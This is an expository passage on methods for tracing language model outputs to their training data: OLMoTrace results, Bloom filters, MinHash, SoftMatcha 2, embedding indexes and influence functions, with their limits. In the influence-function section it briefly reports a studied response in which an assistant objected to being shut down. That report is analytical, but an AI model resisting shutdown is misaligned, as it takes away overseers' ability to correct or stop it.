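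| Version and judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Top five rated 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 55.1% |

The early version ranked spans by length alone and ignored any span that occurred more than ten times. Including the frequent spans raised the average for the top five documents from 1.28 to 1.37, but lowered the average for the first document from 1.73 to 1.56. Ranking spans by unigram probability instead of length then raised the top-five average to 1.44. Extending the text used for BM25 from 100 to 500 tokens around each match raised it to 1.49. Adding the user's prompt to the query made almost no difference.

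Even in the final version, 45% of the documents ranked in the top five were off topic or too general. The true figure could be higher, because Liu and colleagues tuned the system on the same conversations and with the same judge they used to score it. They also report no human ratings of the final version.

### Facts, phrases and calculations

Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts. In their example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the system found the whole phrase in the training data. The user can open the web pages behind the match and decide whether to trust them. At a briefing for reporters, one of the documents matched to a Space Needle answer was somebody's blog, according to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*. Liu and colleagues also note that many pretraining documents occur more than ten times, so ten matching documents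 may all be copies of one text. The matching text may also be wrong. Liu told the news site GeekWire that Ai2 had traced some of its models' false claims to documents with the same errors. Such a match helps explain the error, but it will mislead a user who treats it as confirmation.

The tool can also show that an expression that seems original already appears in the training data. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is short and common enough that the model could have learned it from many places, so the match is better evidence that the phrase is not original than that the model learned it from that particular story.

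The third published example is a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved it correctly, and one step of its solution was in the post-training data, character for character:

10! / (4! (10 − 4)!) = 210

The matched calculation gives the number of ways to choose four things out of ten, which is 210. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reported that the model had memorized the solution. The match supports a weaker conclusion, because the same calculation appears in many different problems. The model may have recalled the number 210 but worked out for itself how to use it.

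GeekWire describes a similar dispute about 36 + 59. Anthropic had traced its model Claude's answer to a complicated process inside the network. Ai2 then found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in its own training data, and GeekWire concluded that the model might simply be repeating its training data. But Ai2 searched the data used to train OLMo, not Claude. Even for a single model, the two findings would be compatible, since a model can train on a sum and also learn a general method of addition. One way to distinguish memorization from a general method would be to compare a model's accuracy on sums in its training data with its accuracy on equally difficult sums that are not.

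### The false knowledge cutoff

The most useful published result explains why Ai2's OLMo 2 13B gave users the wrong knowledge cutoff, which is the date at which a model's training data ends. The model gave the date as August 2023. According to HKUST Library's account of Ai2's launch post, Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace the error to the post-training data and then improved the data for the 32B model. The Decoder also reports that the wrong date came from fine-tuning examples. Liu told VentureBeat more generally that OLMoTrace had revealed that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good".

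Ai2 had described the repair the month before the launch, in *OLMo 2 32B* (2025). The team removed practice dialogues that mentioned a date cutoff, along with preference data in which the better answer mentioned one. *OLMo 2 32B* attributes these mentions to the generation of synthetic data, which is text written by other language models. Most likely, one of those models had stated its own cutoff while writing example answers, and OLMo learned to repeat the date as its own. Ai2 published the cleaned datasets under new names, so anyone can compare them with the old ones.

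This is a good case for exact matching because the false claim contained a specific date and the examples were in a small dataset that Ai2 could edit. It is weaker evidence that the examples caused the claim. Ai2's March announcement does not mention OLMoTrace, and none of these accounts includes the 32B model's answer to the same question. Even if the false date disappeared, removing the examples might not be the reason, because the 32B model also differed from the 13B model in size, mathematics data and reinforcement learning method. Ai2 could settle whether the examples caused the claim by repeating the 13B model's post-training with only those examples removed.

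### Association and cause

The paper warns against treating a match as a cause. Liu made a similar point at the launch briefing, calling the results "associations", some of which might deserve a closer look. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who directs Ai2's language research, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

Ai2's publicity is less cautious. Its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, said at the briefing that the tool shows the source of a model's response, and Ai2 used similar language in its December 2025 newsletter. The published tests measured speed and topical relevance, so they support only the more cautious description. Liu and colleagues also warn that the tool makes it easier to find copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the training data.

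### Olmo 3 and longer responses

At launch, OLMoTrace covered the assistants OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE. In November 2025, Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 and began writing the tool's name as OlmoTrace. It is unclear whether Ai2 has added any of its 2026 models, such as Olmicro. The core of the software is open source, so other groups can set it up for their own models.

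Olmo 3 includes models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes their responses slower to trace. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the 32B reasoning model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. It produced 8,437 tokens. At 960 disk reads per token, tracing the full output on the machine from Ai2's 2025 tests would take about 100 seconds, and the 5% rule would keep 422 spans.

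Willison, a software developer, also tried OlmoTrace in the Playground. He asked Olmo 3 for a short conference biography of himself, and the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents OlmoTrace showed him looked relevant. One matching phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a text about a different person. The AI Economy got a similar result at the launch, when a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary led to a document involving the Soviet Union.

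These results follow from how the tool selects matches. If no training document contains the false claims about Willison, the tool cannot match them and fills its quota with stock phrases from other people's biographies. Documents about him appear only if they share a long enough run of exact words with the response.

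## Sketches and inexact matching

Exact indexes are large, so researchers can save space by replacing the index with a sketch, a small summary of the corpus that gives approximate results for some queries. Exact indexes also cannot find paraphrases, but researchers can find them by accepting matches that are close to the query in wording or meaning.

### Bloom filters

The best-known sketch is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It is a row of m bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions. Each hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any string into a random-looking position in the row. To add a string to the set, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To check a string, it computes the positions again and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the set. If all are 1, the string is probably in the set, but other strings may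 have set those bits.

Suppose a Bloom filter has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and three hash functions. Adding "feelings" sets bits 1, 4 and 7, and adding "emotions" sets bits 2, 4 and 9. The positions for "moods" are 2, 5 and 7. Bit 5 is still 0, so "moods" is certainly not in the set. The positions for "dreams" are 1, 2 and 9, which are all 1, so the filter reports a match although nobody added the word. False positives like this are the only errors a Bloom filter makes.

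Their frequency follows from the three numbers m, k and n, where n is the number of strings in the set. Adding n strings means setting a bit kn times. A particular bit escapes each time with probability 1 − 1/m, so it is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). A string outside the set causes a false positive if all k of its bits are 1, which has a probability of

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

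With 10 bits per string and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is 0.497. About half of the bits are therefore 1, and the false-positive rate is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%, regardless of how long the strings are. The best number of hash functions is (m/n) × ln 2, which is 6.9 for 10 bits per string. With that number, reducing the false-positive rate by a factor of ten takes about 4.8 more bits per string.

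### Data Portraits

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) used Bloom filters to record two training corpora, the Pile and the code used to train StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter programming model. They cut each document into consecutive, non-overlapping 50-character strings and added only these to the filter. Including the overlapping strings would have meant adding about 50 times as many. The filter doesn't record where the cuts fell, so a search checks every 50-character string in the user's passage, including overlapping ones.

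The paper illustrates this with a width of four characters. Suppose the corpus contains the passage abcdefghijklmn, and the cuts produce the stored strings bcde, fghi and jklm. If a user searches for the whole passage, all three strings match. They start exactly four characters apart, so the program chains them into one match, bcdefghijklm. The letters a and n stay unmatched because their stored strings also contain text from outside the passage.

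A search for defg fails, even though the corpus contains it, because a cut runs through the middle. The six-letter passage cdefgh fails too, but a seven-letter passage always succeeds. Stored strings are w characters long and begin at every w-th character, so a passage is certain to contain a complete one only if it has w consecutive positions where a string of that length would fit. A passage of length L has L − w + 1 such positions, so L must be at least 2w − 1, which is 99 characters for a width of 50. A passage of 75 characters has a 26 in 50 chance of a hit. "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings." has only 47 characters, which is shorter than the stored strings, so this filter could never find it, however often it occurred in the corpus.

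A chain can also match text that is not in the corpus, because the filter does not record the order of the strings. A search for fghibcde, for example, would produce a chain of two hits, although the corpus never contains those letters in that order. Marone and Van Durme consider this very unlikely with long strings, unless someone who knows where the corpus was cut deliberately writes such a text. False positives can also produce a wrong chain, but this quickly becomes less likely as chains get longer. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the probability that three hits in a chain are all false is about one in a billion.

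The filter uses 50-character strings because strings of that length are nearly unique. In a large sample of the Pile, 1.6% of the 50-character strings also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 79% of the 10-character strings. Each 50-character string takes up at least 400 bits as plain text but only about 14 bits in the filter. The filter for the Pile is 27 gigabytes (GB), about 3% of the size of the text, and the one for StarCoder's roughly 800 GB of code is 26 GB. A single rented machine with 32 GB of memory runs the StarCoder service, which a code-editor plug-in uses to highlight generated code that overlaps with the training data.

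To test the Pile filter, Marone and Van Durme searched for text from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, after the Pile was made. The false-positive rate was 0.07%, slightly below the intended 0.1%, and no two hits formed a chain. A few hits were real matches, such as a string made up almost entirely of the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center".

The filter cannot return the document that contains a match or the text around it. It also cannot give a count, because adding a string a second time does not change the filter. A user who found a match for an assistant's long self-description would know it was in the corpus, but not whether it came from a practice dialogue or a web page. A developer could narrow down the source by building a separate filter for each stage of training.

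Marone and Van Durme suggest that developers who keep their data secret could publish a filter without publishing the corpus, since the filter doesn't store the text itself. Outsiders could then at least check whether a passage was in the corpus. Leaving out the overlapping strings also makes the text harder to reconstruct. If the filter contained all of them, someone who knew 50 characters of a document could guess the next character, check the guess and continue to the end. Without the overlapping strings, that person would have to guess the next 50 characters at once.

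### MinHash and near-duplicate documents

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, is a sketch for comparing whole documents. Developers mostly use it to remove near-duplicates before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. The method treats a document as a set of shingles, which are short, overlapping runs of words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

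J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" has seven three-word shingles. Replacing "feelings" with "emotions" changes only the last one. The two versions share six of their eight distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.75.

To build the sketch, a program applies a hash function to every shingle in the document and keeps only the smallest value, then repeats this with other hash functions, for 128 in total. For each function, every shingle in A or B is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when the shingle with the smallest value is in both, so the probability of agreement is J. The share of the 128 minima that agree is therefore a good estimate of J. At four bytes per value, each document's sketch takes 512 bytes, however long the document is.

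A corpus of three billion documents has too many pairs to compare one by one. A program can divide each document's 128 values into 16 groups of eight, and compare only documents that agree on all the values in at least one group. The probability that it compares a pair with similarity J is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 99.4% when J is 0.85 and 6% when J is 0.5.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used this method with a threshold of 0.85 to clean a collection of invented encyclopedia articles. They also tried using MinHash to find the article behind a model's answer, but it is poorly suited to that task. If a model copies an answer of ten shingles from an article of 1,000, the similarity between the answer and the article is only 0.01. MinHash is more useful after a search, to check whether the matching documents are copies of the same text.

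### Tables of n-gram counts

Suffix arrays made precomputed n-gram tables unnecessary for searching, but the tables now have another use. In *The Count* (October 2026), Magnusson, Smith and Koh released n-gram counts for the whole Dolma 3 pretraining corpus to improve language models by adding information about frequent next tokens to their input. Standard models needed 46% to 89% more computation to predict text as well as models given this information.

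The main table in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments takes up 797 GB, while an infini-gram index of 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 41 TB. They counted n-grams of up to six tokens, then removed those of four to six tokens that occurred fewer than seven times. The table lists next tokens only for contexts that occur at least 265 times, and it lists at most 32 for each context. It also stores rounded scores instead of exact counts. If a token never follows a context, its score is 0.4 times its score for the same context without the first token.

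Someone studying self-descriptions could use the released counts to compare common phrases without searching the corpus. In the tokenization used earlier, "As an AI language model" has five tokens and "I don't have feelings" has six, so both are short enough. The full sentence is too long, but the count for its rarest six-token part is an upper limit on how often it occurs.

A count table does not identify documents, and pruning removes the rare phrases that are most useful for tracing. Magnusson and colleagues regard counts as less sensitive than text, but they warn that long, rare n-grams, if kept, can reveal fragments of the source.

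### SoftMatcha 2

Sketches save space, but they are no better than exact search at recognizing a paraphrase. SoftMatcha 2, which Yoneda and colleagues built and released in February 2026, finds phrases with similar words in the same order. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and is 1 when they are the same.

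A simple program could list every phrase similar to the query and look up each one in a suffix array, but the list would be long. At a similarity threshold of 0.5, a five-word query typically has about 75,000 similar phrases, counting those with words inserted or left out. Only about 49 of them occur in a test corpus of 8.6 billion tokens.

SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of these lookups by building phrases one word at a time. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each with words similar to "gold", discards any combinations that don't occur in the corpus, and repeats the process with "medal". Discarding these combinations loses no matches, because a longer phrase cannot occur if its beginning does not. The program also keeps a list of common two- and three-word phrases in memory, which saves many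 disk reads.

For phrases of equal length, the system calculates the overall similarity from the word similarities c₁, c₂ and so on:

similarity = 1 − log_β (1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The score for two phrases is close to their lowest word similarity, but the other words affect it slightly. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Inserting or leaving out a word lowers the score, though less for a word like "the" than for one that carries more information.

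Yoneda and colleagues ran inexact searches of up to ten tokens on FineWeb-Edu. The median search took 90 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 278 milliseconds. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also found the British spelling "medallist" and 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", which an exact search for the original phrase would miss.

It also found "olympics silver medalist", with a similarity of 85%. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books". In a French corpus, the phrase for "does not eat meat" ranked above "I consume meat" in a search for "I eat meat". This is a serious weakness for studying self-descriptions, since a search for "I don't have feelings" could return text in which a machine says it does.

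The system compares single words, so it does not match "U.S." with "United States". It also cannot handle queries of more than 12 tokens. It would still miss the practice dialogue with the line "I'm a program, so emotions aren't something I experience", because both the words and their order are different. Matching would be worse with a language model's own tokens. Llama 2 splits "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate", and a search for similar pieces returned nonsense such as "Chococoa".

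Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven AI benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 as probably present, and soft search flagged 36 more. They read these 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, 18 with small changes, such as an added comma, and 11 with different numbers. The other seven were false alarms.

A second test used more thorough paraphrases. GPT-5.4 rewrote 400 sentences from a set of 10,000 documents, and each method had to find the document each sentence came from. Exact matching of four-word phrases succeeded for 65.5% of the sentences, SoftMatcha 2 for 84.3% and BM25 for 82.8%. BM25 did nearly as well as SoftMatcha 2 even though it ignores word order and does not recognize synonyms. With only 400 sentences, the difference of 1.5 percentage points between them could easily be due to chance.

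### Searching by meaning

Embedding search matches text by meaning, without regard to word order. A neural network turns each chunk of text into one vector, called an embedding, and chunks with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The search then looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes an index of this kind for Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. The index covers 1.5 trillion tokens of training text in about 11 billion chunks, most of them roughly 150 to 256 tokens long.

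Each embedding has 1,024 numbers and takes 4,096 bytes, so storing every embedding in full would require 45 TB. The index uses product quantization, which cuts an embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a fixed list. This reduces each embedding to 64 bytes and the whole index to 808 GB. The index also sorts the embeddings into clusters, so a search examines only the clusters nearest the query.

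These shortcuts make the search approximate. When Madsen and colleagues queried the index with 1,000 of its own chunks, the ten closest results included the original chunk 96.8% of the time. This tests the compression, but finding an identical chunk is much easier than finding the source of a new sentence.

To build a query for a real response, the system averages Steerling-8B's internal activity over a chunk of the response. A small network then converts the average into an embedding that the system can compare with the index. Madsen and colleagues call the results "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

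An embedding search would be more likely than SoftMatcha 2 to connect the two denials of feelings, because they mean nearly the same thing. But it would probably also return essays about machine emotions that had little to do with the model's answer. It always returns the closest chunks, even when the corpus contains nothing relevant. It also cannot count how often the corpus expresses an idea.

Li and colleagues showed how hard it is to separate a source from other text on the same topic. They trained nine existing models further on 3,537 invented articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked questions about the invented facts, so they knew the correct source for each question. Some of the rewritten versions kept the topic and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. They tested eleven text search methods, most of them based on embeddings. The best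 method had a correct source among its top ten results in 37.3% of cases on average, although the collection was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. A ranking model they trained for the task reached 52.2%. Four of the five ways of asking disguised the question, for example by adding unrelated text or a role-play, so these averages come from a harder test than ordinary use.

When a question is about a particular person or place, researchers can search for that subject instead of for general meaning. *LMEnt* (2025) describes an index that links each mention of a person, place or other entity to an ID number. Searching for the number finds chunks that use different names for the same entity, and the system can also look up the training step that used each chunk. This kind of search might have found documents about Willison that shared no long phrase with the false biography.

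The sizes below are for different corpora, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Index size | What it returns | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom filter (Data Portraits) | 27 GB for the Pile | Yes or no for each 50-character string | Documents, context, counts, and some passages under 99 characters |
| MinHash | 512 bytes per document with 128 values | Estimated overlap between two documents | Short passages copied from long documents |
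| Pruned n-gram table | 797 GB for Dolma 3 | Scores for frequent next tokens | Documents, rare phrases and long phrases |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens | Similar phrases in the same order, with counts and examples | Reordered text, synonyms of several words, and queries over 12 tokens |
| Embedding index (Steerling-8B) | 808 GB for 1.5 trillion tokens | Chunks with similar meanings | Counts, exact wording, and any sign that no source exists |

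## Influence functions: estimating which documents changed the model

A phrase search returns the same documents no matter which model wrote the phrase. But two models can learn different things from the same text, so a search that ignores the model may miss the documents that led it to write a particular response. Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated how training passages had affected four models from the AI company Anthropic in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One response they studied solved a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, one of the passages ranked most influential came from a lawsuit over the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest, with 52 billion, one of them contained a calculation of how many friends four girls have on average.

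Supporters of this approach can argue that shared words are neither necessary nor sufficient for a document to have taught a model something. Shared words are not necessary because Grosse and colleagues found that English passages influenced the larger models' responses even after they translated the prompts and responses into Korean and Turkish, a connection no string search could make. To see whether shared words are sufficient, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" has exactly the same words, but it helped no more than a sentence that kept the name and left out the office.

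These examples rely on influence scores, so they cannot prove that the scores are right. They illustrate a more general argument that what a model learns from a document depends on what it has already learned and how it stores that knowledge, neither of which is visible in the document's text.

### The influence formula

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel introduced them in 1974. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N documents. A document's loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens, so a lower loss means a better prediction. At this minimum, the gradients of the documents' losses average to zero.

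Now give one document a little extra weight, ε. Its loss gradient, g, pulls the parameters away from the minimum until the other documents pull back equally hard. For a small change in the parameters, Δθ, the opposing pull is HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters settle where

H Δθ + ε g = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g

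The remaining step is to work out what this does to the response. If f is the log-probability of the response and q is the gradient of f, then f changes by about q · Δθ. This gives

change in f ≈ ε × influence, where influence = −qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Adding one copy of the document means setting ε to 1/N, and removing one means setting it to −1/N.

Suppose a model has two parameters and was trained on 1,000 documents. The loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, and the parameters do not interact. The query gradient q is (2, 1).

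| | Document A | Document B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss gradient, g | (−4, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Gradient similarity, −q · g | 8 − 1 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Parameter change per unit of weight, −H⁻¹g | (0.4, −2) | (0.1, 2) |
| Influence | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 |

A second copy of B would raise the log-probability of the response by 2.2/1,000, making the response about 0.22% more likely. A second copy of A would make it about 0.12% less likely, although A's gradient looks more than twice as similar to the query's as B's does. The other documents strongly constrain the first parameter, so A's large gradient on it has little effect. They constrain the second parameter only weakly, and A pushes it in the direction that makes the response less likely.

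### Three approximations

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. All practical methods replace it with something simpler.

Gradient similarity compares the document's gradient with the query's and leaves out the Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, so it would rank A above B in the example. A well-known version, TracIn, averages this comparison over checkpoints saved during training.

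*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method developed at Google DeepMind that corrects for curvature in two rounds. It first divides each number in a gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, using estimates the training software has already made. This is equivalent to keeping only the diagonal of an approximate Hessian. TrackStar then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. The second correction uses correlations among the compressed gradients of both training documents and queries. It gives less weight to features that all the queries share, such as a common question template. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, because documents with unusually large gradients would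 otherwise appear at the top of the results for many queries.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps more of the curvature. It treats the network's layers as independent and describes each with two small tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact table would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have two million in total. The eigenvalue correction, which plain K-FAC skips, then remeasures the curvature along each direction the small tables pick out, adding another million numbers.

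Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC for the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. On their 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older method that can need thousands of steps per query, and more accurate than gradient similarity. Gradient similarity's top-ranked passages had no noticeable connection to the queries.

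### Models of up to 52 billion parameters

For most of their queries, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million passages of 512 tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. Influence was concentrated in a small share of these passages. On a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They report scores on a scale where 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole response by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. These scores are much too low for a few passages to explain a whole response, so many must have contributed.

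For six famous quotations, including the first line of *Anna Karenina*, the top-ranked passages contained the exact words, so a text search would have found the right kind of document. However, the researchers found no clear case of a copied sentence among the assistant's ordinary responses.

In larger models, the connection between a response and its influential passages is more abstract. In one example, a user asked an assistant for false information, and it wrote that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the top 50 passages all shared keywords such as "Nickelback" with the response. For the largest, they included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The same shift appeared in a response where an assistant objected to being shut down. Passages with abstract connections tended to act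 through the middle layers, while passages with shared wording tended to act through the lower and upper layers.

The order of the text also mattered in translation. One passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. With the Mandarin first, its influence fell to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents preceding text in its lower layers and text it is about to produce in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one order does not update how the model represents it in the other order. They add that full training might still teach a model to reverse facts, through processes that influence functions do not capture.

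The influence scores cover only pretraining, although many of the responses came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. For the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", a scan of the pretraining data could rank web pages but would leave out the dialogues used for fine-tuning. It could help explain how the model became able to produce the sentence, but not why the assistant gives it instead of another reply.

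### Answers and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple math problems. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 math problems to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For every response, they ranked the same five million pretraining documents, totaling about 2.5 billion tokens.

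The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the math problems, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet some of the answers were in the data, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems they found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500.

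The influential documents for math problems often showed how to do the calculation. Twenty of the problems asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that gave the formula, or code for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

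If OLMo learns similarly, a page explaining how to count combinations may have contributed more to its AIME solution than the document OLMoTrace matched.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents with the right answers, which a sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed. They consider this unlikely because the relevant answers that were in the sample had little influence. It also seems implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

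### What a scan costs

Influence functions require a lot of computation, mainly because they need a gradient for every document they rank. According to Grosse and colleagues, ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one query would take as much computation as pretraining the model. They tried ranking only 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, but this filter removes the passages that a text search would also miss. Instead, they mostly compressed the gradients of many queries so that they could score all the queries in one pass through the data.

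Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, timed influence functions on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs. Assuming that time grows in proportion to the work, they estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's newer H200 GPUs. But that job is ten million times as large, and by their own conversion the H200s together are only about 209 times as fast as the 16 V100s, so it should take about 48,000 hours, or 2,000 days. Twenty days would be realistic only if the prompts could share about 99% of the work.

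At the measured speed, comparing one prompt with all 3.16 billion training documents of OLMo 2 32B Instruct would take 3.6 years, even using the small model's gradients. OLMoTrace searches the same documents in under five seconds. Influence functions are much more practical for the 1.7 million post-training documents, from which an assistant learns how to talk about itself, because comparing a prompt with those would take only about 17 hours.

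Storing compressed gradients avoids recomputing them for every new query. With TrackStar, Chang and colleagues ranked all 365 million passages in their corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters. The corpus had 160 billion tokens, about 3.5% of the number in OLMo 2's training data. At two bytes per number, the stored gradients would take up about 48 TB, while an infini-gram index of the same text would need 1.1 TB.

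Most of the progress in 2026 has been in reducing this storage. *LoRIF* (January 2026) describes storing each gradient as a product of small tables. This took up 2.3 to 20 times less space than an earlier method, LoGRA, and also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, September 2026) goes further by keeping only one bit for each number in a compressed gradient. On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method was competitive with others that used over 100 times as much storage per document.

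*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) instead proposes using only the gradients at the output layer, where the signal is strongest. This saves a lot of computation, but it may favor shared wording, since Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract connections in the middle layers.

### Objections and replies

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which almost never happens with a large neural network. Developers stop training earlier, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. In the two-parameter example, a curvature of zero along the second parameter would mean dividing by zero. A curvature of −0.5 would change B's influence from 2.2 to −1.8.

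The main defense is in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Juhan Bae, Roger Grosse and others. They found that influence functions were often poor at predicting the result of retraining a network without a document, but accurate for a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. To define it, they start from the finished model and look for the parameters that minimize

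(average change in outputs on the training data) + ε × (loss on the document) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the finished parameters)

The first term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the finished model. The last term discourages large changes in the parameters. The influence on the response is then

influence = −qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g

G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, is a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. Adding a positive damping term λ to the curvature in every direction prevents division by zero.

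The scores also depend on the damping term λ, which Grosse and colleagues set to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example, that setting would reduce B's influence from 2.2 to 1.2 and raise A's from −1.2 to −0.2. With λ = 10, A would have a positive influence and rank above B, as it does under gradient similarity.

The defense makes the formula usable, but the formula then describes what a little more training on a document would do to the finished model, not how the model would behave if the document had never been in the training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the new quantity captures the training effects they care about, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations of the network during training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead justify influence functions by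 deriving them from a method that follows a document's effect through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

Another objection is that the effect of removing one document is unstable. Training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and document order are random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the data alone led to inconsistent scores from influence functions, TracIn and a related method called TRAK. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by measuring the effect on the whole range of models a dataset could produce, rather than on a single model. This definition is sensible, but it cannot explain what happened in the training run that produced a particular assistant.

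Another problem is that the formula scores a group of documents by adding up their individual scores, so it ignores that one copy of a common phrase can make up for the loss of another. Ruis and colleagues have some evidence that the scores are still useful for groups. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, removed training documents according to their influence and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity.

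Reinforcement learning makes influence harder still to estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that a learner can affect its own future training data. If an assistant trains on responses it has written, removing an early example may change the later ones, and a score for a fixed dataset leaves out this effect.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism of the method, which performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. They also argue that the method's definition of influence is flawed, because a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behavior.

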